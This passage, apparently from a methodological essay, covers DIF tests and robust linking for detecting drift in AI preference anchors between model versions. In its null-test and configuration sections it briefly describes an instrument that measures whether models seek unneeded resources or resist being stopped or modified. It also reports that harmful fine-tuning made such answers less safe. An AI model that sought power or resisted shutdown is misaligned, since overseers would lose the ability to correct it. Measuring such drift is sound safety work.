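The share of items flagged for DIF depends heavily on the detection method. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) compared students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question entrance exam. One standard method flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the exam questions. Another, applied to the same answers with a stricter effect-size rule, flagged 10 on each test. The chatbots included an older and a newer version from each of three companies, but the researchers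 pooled them, so the results don't show how any question changed between versions.

DIF is also common in translated tests. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred open models the same questions in several languages. They used the quarter of questions with the steadiest difficulty rankings as anchors and tested the rest for DIF against English. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages, an average of 48% of the tested questions had DIF, and the mean shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. On Global MMLU, a knowledge test in seven languages, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits, and Swahili had the highest rate of DIF, at 69%.

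These percentages exclude the anchor items. If the anchors were all as stable as the analysis assumes, the rates for the complete tests would be about 36% and 24%. The mean shifts should also be revised down somewhat, because they average the size of each shift regardless of direction, and estimation error alone makes that average larger than zero.

The 48% and 32% figures show that shifts of more than a logit can be common when something disturbs a set of items, but they don't predict how many anchors a model update will move. Translating a test from English to Swahili changes the wording for the same models, so a bad translation can make one question harder for nearly all of them. An update keeps the wording and changes the respondent, so its effect on an item depends on what the new version learned. Dhar and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty from about a hundred models,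 while a comparison of two versions has one respondent on each side. The figures are still a good reason not to translate anchors halfway through a series of comparisons.

### Movement in values and political stances

Studies of values are closer in subject to preference anchors, but they mostly report averages for a topic or questionnaire. For example, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 changed within two months, but their finding concerns long conversations and doesn't give a drift rate for individual items.

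Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through training in *Value Drifts*. At many checkpoints, they asked 550 open-ended questions on eleven topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Most of the movement came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive stance by 15.

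The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning, because the two answers in standard datasets usually express similar values. When they used a dataset built so that the values differed, preference optimization could also change the model's stances. Even with standard data, one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 27 percentage points. For an anchor item that started at 50%, that would be a shift of 1.2 logits.

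If these results extend to commercial models, a release trained on new fine-tuning data should put more anchors at risk of drift than one with only a light round of preference training. Developers rarely disclose enough for an analyst to tell which kind of training a release had. The experiments also start from base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they probably overstate the change between two finished releases. A more neutral stance in free text may not change the model's answer to a forced-choice item, where it has to pick an option.

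Value comparisons can also depend on the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the 62-statement Political Compass questionnaire to five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten model pairs on each political axis. Some of the reversed pairs had been close together, and the size and occasionally the direction of the language effects depended on the wording. Anyone reporting that a newer GPT model has moved to the left of an older one should therefore check whether this holds in more than one language.

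### What ability results imply for preference anchors

No one has measured a drift rate for preference anchors, but the ability results give some idea of what to prepare for. Suppose 21% of anchors changed, typically by 50 percentage points, as Llama's questions did. A 50-point change is at least 2.2 logits, the size of a move from 25% to 75%. If the directions were random, the standard deviation of drift across all the anchors would be about 1 logit, and mean linking with ten anchors would typically be off by about 0.3 logits. If all the drifting anchors moved the same way, the error would be about 0.46 logits regardless of the number of anchors.

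Preference anchors could easily be more stable than exam questions. Developers train models to answer exam questions correctly, but hardly anyone trains a model to prefer one ordinary object to another, such as a kayak to a desk lamp. An option's utility is also estimated from comparisons with many other options, so an odd change in one comparison affects it less than misreading a graph affects the result on an exam question. However, developers do train models directly on how to respond to weapons, politics and privacy, so anchors on those subjects could be less stable than exam questions.

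Measuring the drift rate for preferences would not take much more data than researchers already collect. Mazeika and colleagues use each outcome in about 36 pairs and collect twenty answers per pair, or roughly 720 answers per outcome, while Xu and Wu used fifty per item. A first estimate would require giving the same pairs to two successive versions of one model, with the same prompts and the same rule for refusals.

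## Testing each anchor for drift

Once two successive versions of a model have answered the same pairs, an analyst can check each anchor individually. The formal tests come from human testing, and some need adapting to compare model versions. But an analyst can see several problems in the raw responses before fitting a utility.

### Checks that need no choice model

The obvious first check is to count refusals by anchor and version. If the refusal rate for the hunting rifle rises from 0% to 45%, the change is clear without a significance test. Unreadable replies are worth counting separately, because a sudden rise in them usually means the answer format has changed.

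The analyst can then check how often the model favours the same option in both orders. If agreement falls for every anchor, the new version probably leans more towards one answer letter or has become less decisive. If it falls for only one anchor, the model may have become neutral about that option. Agreement also falls when an anchor's utility moves closer to its opponents', so a drop justifies further checks but doesn't prove a fault.

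An analyst can run a null test, querying the same version twice and analysing the two samples as if they came from different versions, to see how much samples differ when nothing has changed. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a thorough null test, though it measures safety behaviour, not preferences. Kaplan used 30 questions on whether a model seeks resources it doesn't need, 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 plainly harmful requests. Forty configurations of two small open models answered everything twice. In the 120 comparisons of a configuration with itself, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero three times; chance alone would produce about six.

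Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the method would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the questions about seeking resources, this was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the safe answer 95% of the time, 6.5 points for one that gave it 85% of the time, and 11 points for one that gave it 63% of the time. The difference is mostly due to the percentage scale. The smallest detectable drift was similar in logits, since a fall from 95% to 92% is 0.5 logits and a fall from 63% to 52% is 0.45.

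Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The AI classifier that scored the replies contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better classifier. In a preliminary run, the scores for two of seven kinds of behaviour clearly changed while the overall score didn't, which shows why it is worth testing items separately.

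A null test measures only the noise that differs between its two samples. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, a variation that two samples from one session would not reveal. For anchors, collecting the second sample on another day would be sensible.

### Comparing an anchor's two utilities

Frederic Lord's test of item difficulties is a Wald test, which divides an apparent shift by its standard error. To apply it to anchors, the analyst links the two fits by making the same set of anchors sum to zero in each, and then calculates

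z = (new utility − old utility) / √(SE_new² + SE_old²)

The usual cutoff for flagging an anchor is ±1.96, because values beyond it occur by chance about 5% of the time. *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015) uses this test for the Rasch model, and the same test applies unchanged to Bradley-Terry utilities.

The standard errors also depend on the linking. If the software fixes the first option's utility at zero, that option's standard error is also zero, and every other standard error is for the difference between an option and the first. Kopf and colleagues give a matrix formula that converts both the estimates and their standard errors to a new set of anchors. An analyst who shifts the utilities but keeps the software's original standard errors will get the wrong z statistic.

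The Wald test works badly for very large drifts. Suppose the old version chose an anchor 50 times out of 100 against a stable opponent. The table shows how the test behaves as the anchor's wins in the new version fall.

| Wins in the new version (of 100) | Estimated drift (logits) | Wald z | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | −5.7 | 41 |
| 1 | −4.6 | −4.5 | 77 |
| 0 | no finite estimate | close to 0 | 86 |

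As an anchor's number of wins approaches zero, the standard error of its estimated drift grows faster than the estimate itself. The Wald test can therefore fail to flag an anchor that the new version never picks.

The likelihood-ratio test avoids this by comparing how well two models fit the same data. The analyst pools the choices from both versions, using log-odds of u_i − u_j for the old version and D(u_i − u_j) for the new one, where D allows for a change in decisiveness. In the first fit, each anchor has a single utility for both versions. In the second, the anchor under test gets a separate utility in the new version. The statistic is

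G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with the anchor free − log-likelihood with the anchor fixed)

and the 5% cutoff is 3.84. This also suits paired choices well. It takes one extra fit per anchor, and the result is only as good as the assumption that the other fixed anchors haven't moved.

Both tests look at one utility per anchor, so they can miss non-uniform drift, in which the anchor gains against some opponents and loses against others. Lord's chi-square extends the Wald test to two quantities at once. For an exam question, these are its difficulty and its discrimination. In Thurstone's model of choices, they could be an option's mean μ and its standard deviation σ, after linking has put both on the same unit. The statistic is

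χ² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

where d holds the two differences between versions and S is their covariance matrix, and the 5% cutoff is 5.99. An option that kept its average utility but became more erratic could pass the Wald test and fail this one.

### Comparing results against the same opponents

The Mantel-Haenszel test needs no utilities at all. In an exam, it sorts pupils into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of answering a question correctly within each band, and pools the results. With paired choices, opponents can replace the score bands. The pooled odds ratio is

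Σ (old wins × new losses / n) ÷ Σ (old losses × new wins / n)

with one term per opponent, where n is the number of choices against that opponent in both versions together. Suppose an anchor beats three opponents 73, 50 and 27 times out of 100 in the old version, and 50, 27 and 12 times in the new one. The ratio is 48.4/17.9, or 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 1.0, so the anchor has fallen by 1 logit relative to those opponents.

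The test requires both versions to face the same opponents, which adaptive pair selection doesn't guarantee. The test can also miss non-uniform drift completely. Suppose an anchor's choices become partly random, so that its win rates against a strong, an equal and a weak opponent change from 12%, 50% and 88% to 27%, 50% and 73%. The two sums are then identical, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the test detects no drift.

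Logistic regression can detect this case. For each choice that involves the anchor, the analyst models

log-odds of the anchor winning = β₀ + β₁x + β₂g + β₃xg

where x is the opponent's old utility and g is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new. Uniform drift appears in β₂ and non-uniform drift in β₃. For the partly random anchor, β₂ is zero, but the slope changes from −1 to about −0.5, so β₃ is about 0.5. If the whole version has become less decisive, every anchor will show a similar change in slope, so only a change peculiar to one anchor suggests drift. Opponents that have themselves drifted will distort the result, as they do in the other tests.

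Some testing programmes screen anchors with a simpler statistic, the robust z:

robust z = (anchor's shift − median shift) / (0.74 × interquartile range of the shifts)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, and multiplying it by 0.74 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Subtracting the median removes any constant difference between the scales, so the analyst doesn't have to link the origins first. Suppose ten anchors have measured shifts of −3.2, −2.9, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The median is −0.05, and the middle half runs from −0.4 to 0.2. The first two anchors score −7.1 and −6.4, and the rest score between −1.3 and 1.3. A typical cutoff of 1.645 therefore flags only the two anchors that drifted.

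But if the next two anchors had also fallen by about 3, the middle half of the shifts would run from −2.9 to 0.2. All four fallen anchors would then pass, with scores between −1.2 and −1.4, even though the other six were stable. The robust z also ignores how precisely each shift was measured, so in a large study where the anchors hardly moved, it may flag a trivial difference.

### Evidence from forced-choice questionnaires

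Psychologists have tried DIF tests on forced-choice questionnaires, which measure several traits in people. Respondents typically see blocks of three statements, such as "I do not enjoy working in a group", and rank them by how well each describes them. Plantz (2024), in *Advancing Validity Evidence and Methodology for Forced-Choice Assessment*, rules out Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression for such data because both assume that the test measures one trait. This objection seems weaker for AI preferences, because the analyst has already assumed a single utility scale and can match on the opponent instead of a total score.

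In *Detecting DIF in Multidimensional Forced Choice Measures*, Stark, Joo and Lee (2020) used a Wald test within a Thurstonian model, in which each statement has a utility that depends on the respondent's traits. They compared a free-baseline analysis, which holds a few anchor blocks equal between the groups and tests all the others, with a constrained-baseline analysis, which holds every block equal except the one under test. According to Plantz, the free-baseline analysis correctly identified DIF blocks more than 95% of the time in nearly all conditions, and the constrained-baseline analysis did much worse. But the researchers knew which simulated blocks had DIF and used blocks without it as anchors.

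Plantz repeated the exercise with bad anchors. The simulation covered 336 conditions, with 500 datasets per condition and 1,000 or 2,000 respondents per dataset. In 40% to 60% of the blocks, one statement was 0.3 or 0.6 standardized units more attractive to one group. The free-baseline test again worked well when all anchors were clean. When half or all the anchor blocks had DIF, false alarms became much more common and the power to detect real DIF became inconsistent. Plantz concludes that researchers still lack a reliable DIF method for forced-choice questionnaires.

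This was a severe test, because an analyst would be unlucky to pick an anchor set with DIF in half its blocks. But all the simulated DIF favoured the same group, and a model update that only increases refusals would also push anchors in one direction. Plantz's model fixes one statement in each block at zero and tests the other two together, so a significant result flags the block but doesn't show which of its three statements changed.

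*Detecting DIF in Forced-Choice Assessments*, the plan for this simulation, describes a compromise between the two baselines. The analyst first runs the constrained baseline to find blocks that show no DIF, then uses those blocks as anchors in a free-baseline run. This is a short form of purification, in which the analyst removes flagged anchors and retests the rest until the set stops changing.

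### Purifying the ten anchors

In the ten-anchor example, eight anchors are stable and two have fallen by 3 logits. Suppose each anchor's utility has a standard error of 0.2 in each version, roughly what 100 choices against evenly matched opponents would give. The standard error of an anchor's shift is then √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28.

The analyst first tests each anchor against the average of the other nine. For a stable anchor, those nine include both anchors that fell, so their average has dropped by 6/9 and the stable anchor appears to rise by 0.67. The average of the nine also has error, which raises the standard error to 0.28 × √(1 + 1/9), or 0.30. This gives a z of about 2.2, so the test wrongly flags the anchor. With sampling noise, the test would flag about five of the eight stable anchors in a typical run, along with the two that fell.

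Removing only the anchor with the largest absolute z and then testing again is much better than removing every flagged anchor at once, which might leave only three.

| Anchors in the set | Stable anchor appears to move by (z) | Fallen anchor appears to move by (z) | Error in an unchanged target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | +0.67 (2.2) | −2.67 (−8.9) | +0.60 |
| One fallen anchor removed | +0.38 (1.25) | −3.00 (−10) | +0.33 |
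| Both removed | 0 | none left | 0 |

After the first removal, most of the stable anchors pass, but noise still pushes a few over the cutoff. The second fallen anchor now stands out even more. Once the analyst removes it, the remaining eight differ only by noise, and the target's error disappears.

Chen and colleagues point out that purification also relies on a reasonably large set of clean items. If six of the ten anchors had fallen by 3, purification would remove the four clean ones one after another and keep the six that had drifted.

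### Choosing the first anchors

The first round produced false alarms because the analyst tested each anchor against a set that still contained the drifted ones. Test developers call this contamination, and Kopf and colleagues compared ways to avoid it when the analyst does not know in advance which items are clean. They excluded strategies that rely on content experts because earlier studies had found the experts' judgements unreliable.

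One common strategy tests every item against all the others, as above, but uses the results only to rank the items. *Anchor Point Selection* describes a version that keeps the four items with the smallest apparent DIF. This would work in the ten-anchor example. The stable anchors appear to move by 0.67 and the fallen ones by 2.67, so the four items kept would all be stable, even though the test flagged many stable anchors. However, the strategy assumes that DIF in opposite directions cancels out, and simulations have found severely inflated false alarm rates when it doesn't.

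Another approach tests each anchor against every other anchor, one at a time. With ten anchors, each one is tested nine times. A stable anchor shows drift in only the two tests against fallen anchors, while a fallen anchor shows it in at least eight. These counts separate the two groups clearly because no test averages good anchors with bad ones. The approach would work even with six drifted anchors, provided that they drifted by clearly different amounts.

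Kopf and colleagues proposed three new selection strategies. In their simulations, these outperformed the existing strategies and reliably found suitable anchors when the samples were large enough. They combined each strategy with either a fixed set of four anchors or a set that grows. The growing set, which they had introduced in *A Framework for Anchor Methods and an Iterative Forward Approach* (2014), starts with the best-ranked item and adds the next one as long as the set is smaller than the number of items that currently show no DIF. The *anchor* function in the R package psychotools offers eleven selection strategies. For a fixed set of several anchors, its default ranks items by how many of their single-anchor p-values exceed a threshold.

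Four anchors give nearly as much precision as nine. If m clean anchors have independent errors, the standard error for a tested item is 0.28 × √(1 + 1/m), which is 0.40 with one anchor, 0.32 with four and 0.30 with nine. A small set of well-chosen anchors is therefore enough for testing the other candidates, and those that pass can join the final set.

### Small drifts and many tests

Purification worked in the example because the two drifts were large. With 100 choices per anchor in each version, a drift of 0.5 logits is only about 1.8 standard errors, so the test would flag it about 42% of the time, or slightly less after allowing for error in the other anchors. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 250 choices per anchor in each version. Mazeika and colleagues collect roughly 720 answers per outcome, which would lower the smallest reliably detectable drift to about 0.3 logits at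 best.

Many small drifts in the same direction are the harder problem. Suppose six of the ten anchors fall by 0.5 and the other four don't move. Mean linking then makes every unchanged target appear to rise by 0.3. Tested against the other nine, a drifted anchor appears to fall by only 0.22, and the test flags it about 12% of the time. A stable anchor appears to rise by 0.33, and the test flags it about 20% of the time. The analyst would probably see one or two flags, each about as likely to be on a stable anchor as on a drifted one.

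Testing ten anchors at the 5% level also gives about a 40% chance of at least one false flag when nothing has drifted. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten anchors, that would cut the chance of detecting a drift of 0.5 from 42% to 15%. This seems a poor choice for screening anchors, because keeping a drifted anchor biases every target, while losing one sound anchor out of ten barely affects precision. The correction makes more sense when the analyst wants to report that a particular option changed.

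In large studies, by contrast, even trivial drift becomes statistically significant. Researchers who test people usually address this by also requiring a minimum effect size. *Psychometric validation of a brief self-report measure of misophonia symptoms*, a study of a questionnaire about extreme reactions to certain sounds, kept an item as an anchor if its standardized DIF was below 0.2, whatever the p-value. Analyses of PROMIS, a large American set of health questionnaires, also use effect sizes to decide which DIF matters. Teresi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Item Functioning Analyses of the Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System (PROMIS®)*, found that several ways of calculating effect sizes gave fairly consistent results, especially for the items with the most DIF.

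For preference anchors, the drift threshold should depend on how much error the study can tolerate. Under mean linking with ten anchors, a drift of 0.3 in one anchor shifts the targets by only 0.03. But if all ten drift by 0.3 in the same direction, the targets shift by 0.3. Limiting each anchor's drift to 0.3 therefore guarantees only that the resulting error in the targets is no more than 0.3.

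When a test detects no drift, the report should also state how much drift the data allow. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If an anchor's measured shift is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.28, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.57, and the bound is ±0.57. The anchor passes the Wald test easily, but it could still have drifted by half a logit.

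### One version is only one respondent

All these standard errors treat each sampled answer as independent, which is correct if the question is how a version responds to these exact prompts. But researchers usually want to know what the version prefers, and for that question a thousand answers to one prompt are a bit like a thousand answers from one pupil. In a human DIF study, the differences between people in each group show how far the result would generalize to other people. A single model version has no such group, so the analyst has to decide what to vary.

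Varying the wording is the most natural choice. Suppose an update's effect on the rifle's utility differs from one wording to another with a standard deviation of τ = 0.5 logits. If the analyst uses W wordings and the sampling error for all the answers together is s, then

standard error of the average shift = √(τ²/W + s²)

With 1,000 evenly matched choices in each version, s is 0.09. If all 1,000 use the same wording, the true standard error is 0.51, but a test that treats the answers as if they came from independent people gives 0.09. Spreading the 1,000 choices over ten wordings reduces the true standard error to 0.18. A shift of 0.3 would look highly significant with a standard error of 0.09, but would not be significant with 0.51 or 0.18.

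Kaplan used six paraphrases of each of 60 questions about dispositions, but calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent evidence about a disposition. Kaplan also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. For a claim about the rifle alone, the analyst should resample the wordings of the rifle prompt, while a claim about a whole group of options requires resampling the options. In either case, the old and new answers to each wording should stay together, so that anything they share cancels out. Paraphrases that one model wrote from the same original may also be too alike, which would make τ look smaller than it is.

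Another possibility is to have the model answer as different personas, such as a nurse, a farmer or a retired soldier. The answers would resemble those of a group of respondents, and exam software could analyse them with little change. But they would all come from the same model, and the rifle's utility to an imagined soldier is not its utility to the assistant. If an update changed how the model plays roles, that would appear in the results as drift in the anchors.

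Testing a model in several configurations, such as different system prompts or reasoning settings, can show whether a result holds more widely, but averaging over them can hide drift. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful, and compared it with a model trained only on correct advice. Its rate of safe answers about seeking resources was 30 points lower with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points lower with reasoning on, a statistically undetectable difference. The average, about 16 points, would describe neither setting. An analyst should test the anchors separately in every configuration that matters, or fit a model in which drift can depend on the configuration. *A Framework for Detecting Both Main Effect and Interactive DIF* develops tests of this kind for forced-choice questionnaires, with people grouped by several characteristics at once.

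None of these replicates measures chance differences between training runs. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different random seed, and the results agreed within their margins of error. Commercial developers normally release a model from one training run, so outside analysts can measure how an anchor differs between two releases but can't tell whether repeating the training would produce the same difference.

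## Estimates that tolerate some drifting anchors

Purification requires the analyst to decide whether each anchor has drifted before linking the versions. With noisy data some of these decisions will be wrong, and the final estimate doesn't account for that uncertainty. Alternatively, the analyst can link the versions with a statistic that a few drifted anchors can't move far, without having to identify those anchors.

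### The median shift

Let y_k be anchor k's raw shift, which is its fitted utility in the new version minus its fitted utility in the old one. If both versions are equally decisive, y_k is the anchor's drift plus the arbitrary constant that linking has to remove. Mean linking estimates this constant as the c that minimises Σ(y_k − c)², whereas the median minimises Σ|y_k − c|.

In the ten-anchor example, suppose the true constant is 0, so that eight raw shifts are 0 and two are −3. The absolute distances from c to the shifts add up to 6 at c = 0, 9.6 at c = −0.6 (the mean) and 24 at c = −3. The median minimizes this sum, so it is 0, and using it removes the error of 0.6 in every unchanged target. The median would still be 0 if the two anchors had fallen by 30.

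Sampling noise brings back a little of the error. The two fallen anchors rank lowest, so the median lies among the lower half of the stable anchors. With a standard error of 0.28 per raw shift, the median is about −0.09 on average. When no anchor has drifted, the median's standard error is about 18% larger than the mean's.

The median becomes unreliable when at least half the anchors drift in the same direction. If six of the ten anchors fall by 3, the median is −3, so every unchanged target appears to rise by 3, compared with 1.8 under mean linking. If exactly five fall by 3, every value between −3 and 0 minimises the sum of absolute deviations, and the median is usually taken as the midpoint, −1.5.

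Chen and colleagues prove that when all items discriminate equally, as options do in a Bradley-Terry fit, the median is right exactly when fewer than half have drifted up and fewer than half have drifted down. Eight of ten anchors could therefore drift without affecting the median if four rose and four fell. But if six fell by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the median would be −0.75, even though the four stable anchors are the only ones that give the same estimate.

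The median corrects only the origin. To also correct the unit, an analyst could plot the anchors' new utilities against their old ones and fit the line that minimises the sum of the absolute vertical distances. If the two fallen anchors started at the average, this line passes exactly through the other eight. Drifted anchors at the ends of the scale affect the slope more, so it takes fewer of them to distort the fit.

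### Intervals that allow for the choice of origin

Chen and colleagues build a full DIF method on the same idea. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. They first fit the model with an arbitrary item as the anchor, then find the constant that minimises the sum. Wallin and Huang point out that this constant is the ordinary median when all items discriminate equally and a weighted median otherwise. When discriminations vary by a factor of two, the right answer is guaranteed if more than two-thirds of the items are free of DIF.

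The main advantage over purification is in the p-values. Purification tests each item as if the current anchors had been known in advance, even though it chose them using the same data. Chen and colleagues therefore warn in the published version of their paper that purification's false-alarm rate may not match the nominal rate. Their own method draws thousands of sets of estimates from the sampling distribution of the first fit and recalculates the constant for each, so the resulting intervals include the uncertainty about the origin. An analyst could do the same with two Bradley-Terry fits by recalculating the anchors' median in every draw.

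The method was tested on simulated exams with 25 questions and 500 or 1,000 respondents. DIF affected 5, 10 or 14 questions, by 0.6 to 0.7 logits in some settings and 1.2 to 1.4 in others. The target was for at most 5% of flags to be false, and the actual rate was between 1.7% and 4.4%. In every setting, the method was also better at ranking DIF questions above clean ones than a likelihood-ratio test given five true anchors.

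In the simulation, the method still worked when 14 of the 25 questions drifted because they drifted in different directions. Eight of the effects were positive and six were negative, so neither direction reached half of the questions, and all the settings satisfied the condition for the method to work. If all 14 had drifted in the same direction, the median would have been wrong. The simulation is good evidence that the method handles mixed drift, but it provides little evidence about an update that only increases refusals.

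### Giving distant anchors no weight

The median depends on the ranking of the raw shifts and takes no account of how precisely each was measured. Halpin (2025), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, treats DIF items as outliers when estimating the link between two scales. His estimate solves

Σ ψ((y_k − c) / s_k) = 0

where s_k depends on the sampling error of y_k. The function ψ is "redescending", meaning that an anchor's influence first grows with its distance from c and then falls back to zero. Halpin sets the cutoff so that a clean item would lose all its influence only as often as the chosen false-alarm rate, for example 5% of the time.

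A common redescending rule gives an anchor that is z standard errors from c a weight of (1 − (z/1.96)²)², or zero if z is beyond 1.96. If the calculation starts at the median of the ten anchors, the two that fell are more than ten standard errors away and get no weight, so the estimate becomes an average of the other eight. If it starts at the mean, −0.6, the stable anchors are also too far away, at 2.1 standard errors, and in noise-free data all ten anchors get zero weight.

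The starting value also determines the method's breakdown point, the share of bad items at which the error can become arbitrarily large. With a good starting value, the breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for this kind of estimate. Halpin calls such guarantees "quite weak", because an error can be bounded and still be large enough to matter. In his simulations, the method compared favourably with existing ones. He also cites evidence that purification no longer controls the false alarm rate once about a quarter of the items are biased in the same direction.

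Earlier researchers considered omitting outliers when linking tests but decided against it because doing so changes the content that the anchors cover. The same could happen with preferences. If the estimate gives no weight to any anchor about weapons, only the anchors about kayaks and desk lamps set the scale. This may be the right choice, but the analyst should list the anchors that received no weight.

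### Penalising drift inside the choice model

Penalised methods estimate the drifts and the utilities together. In the version for paired choices, each anchor's utility in the new version would be its old utility plus a drift d_k, and the fit would minimise

−log-likelihood + λ Σ|d_k|

This lasso penalty sets many of the drifts to exactly zero, and a larger λ produces more zeros. According to Wallin and Huang, Magis and colleagues introduced the approach for DIF in 2015, and Belzak and Bauer (2020) used it to select anchors and find DIF in the two-parameter model. Belzak and Bauer's procedure fits the model at a series of λ values and uses BIC, which balances fit against the number of parameters, to choose one.

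The penalty also determines the origin, which makes the lasso a compromise between the mean and the median. Suppose the likelihood is roughly normal and the penalty reduces the size of every drift estimate by 0.5 logits. In the ten-anchor example, the fit then estimates the two large drifts as −2.4 instead of −3. The origin shifts to absorb part of this reduction, so unchanged targets appear to rise by 0.125. As the penalty approaches zero, this error disappears and the solution becomes the median. If the penalty is large enough to set all ten drift estimates to zero, the error is 0.6, as in mean linking.

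Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2025) note in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* that this shrinkage also prevents valid p-values for individual items. Refitting without the penalty removes much of the shrinkage, but not the uncertainty from selecting which drifts to set to zero.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the lasso was much worse than their own method at finding small DIF. For effects of about 0.65 logits, the probability of ranking a DIF question above one without DIF was 0.67 to 0.82 for the lasso and 0.91 to 0.99 for their method, where 0.5 is chance. For effects twice as large, both methods scored above 0.9. On real data from three personality scales answered by 1,432 people, both methods flagged 18 items for gender DIF but disagreed on another 16.

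### Alignment and the choice of exponent

Asparouhov and Muthén (2014) developed the alignment method for comparisons among many groups. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) describes its two steps. The analyst fits each group separately, with no items held equal, and then chooses the groups' means and variances to make the item parameters as similar as possible overall. For two equally decisive versions, the second step amounts to minimising

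Σ |y_k − c|^p

When the exponent p is 2, the answer is the mean, and when p is 1, it is the median. When p is below 1, one large difference counts less than several small ones, so the answer moves towards the largest group of anchors that agree. In the example where six anchors fell by six different amounts, p = 0.25 gives the correct answer of 0.

Software users can turn this protection off by accident. The default exponent in the R package *sirt* is 0.25, but *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) used 2, following advice for analysts who judge the result by R², which the default can bias. An exponent of 2 may suit that diagnostic, but it amounts to mean linking, so it doesn't protect against a few badly drifted anchors. With a low exponent, though, each anchor's raw shift becomes a local minimum, and the software may stop at the wrong one.

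*Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) adds that alignment doesn't directly estimate how much each item has drifted, and that the version with p = 1 needs its own assumption about the pattern of DIF to give the right answer in large samples. With preferences, a change in decisiveness must also be handled separately, because a Bradley-Terry fit has no discriminations to set the unit.

### Soft anchors and a horseshoe prior

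A Bayesian analyst can allow every anchor to drift slightly by giving each drift a normal prior centred on zero. This prior penalises the square of each drift, so if the anchors are equally well measured, the resulting origin is the same as in mean linking. Two anchors that fall by 3 therefore bias it just as much.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, combined normal priors with one that tolerates large drifts. They put 315 harmful prompts to 61 model configurations in ten languages, ten times each. The configurations were 16 models run at up to four sampling settings. The groups in this DIF analysis are languages, not versions. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

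σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ is the logistic function and α_i is the prompt's discrimination. θ_j is the model's general safety and δ_jL its adjustment for the language. β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ_L is the language's overall difficulty, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. τ_iL is therefore the DIF, and it plays the same role as an anchor's drift. γ_L plays the role of the linking constant.

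To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. They then calculated Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, averaged it across languages, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. Purification had left them with no anchors, because almost any prompt shows DIF in at least one of nine languages. It could also leave no anchors across a long series of model versions.

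Zhang and colleagues gave the τ values of the 40 prompts a tight normal prior, N(0, 0.01), instead of fixing them at zero, because these prompts were only comparatively stable. They gave the other prompts' τ values a horseshoe prior, which is also normal and centred on zero but lets each τ have its own spread. The spreads are drawn from a distribution with a lot of weight near zero and a long tail, so most τ values shrink almost to zero, while a few stay large if the data support them. The horseshoe prior also helped separate γ from τ. The correlation between a language's γ and its average τ was 0.08 in absolute value, compared with 0.19 under a normal prior.

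They checked the anchor selection on simulated data of the same dimensions, in which they controlled which prompts had DIF. The typical effect was 0.46 logits, and they ran each condition 300 times. The table shows the percentage of the 40 selected anchors that had DIF. Choosing anchors at random would give about the percentage in the first column.

| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | 59% harder, 41% easier | All harder |
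|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The selection is excellent when DIF is balanced, even if half the prompts are affected. When all the DIF is in the same direction, the selection is little better than chance with 40% of prompts affected and worse than chance with 50%. The middle column uses effects drawn from Zhang and colleagues' own fitted values, so they describe it as a check of self-consistency, not independent validation.

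The simulation results don't include the error in the final estimates, but a rough calculation is possible. If the anchors' average alone set the origin, having 60.4% of them off by 0.46 logits would shift everything else by 0.28 logits. At 25% DIF in one direction, the shift would be only 0.04. The horseshoe on the remaining prompts might raise or lower these figures.

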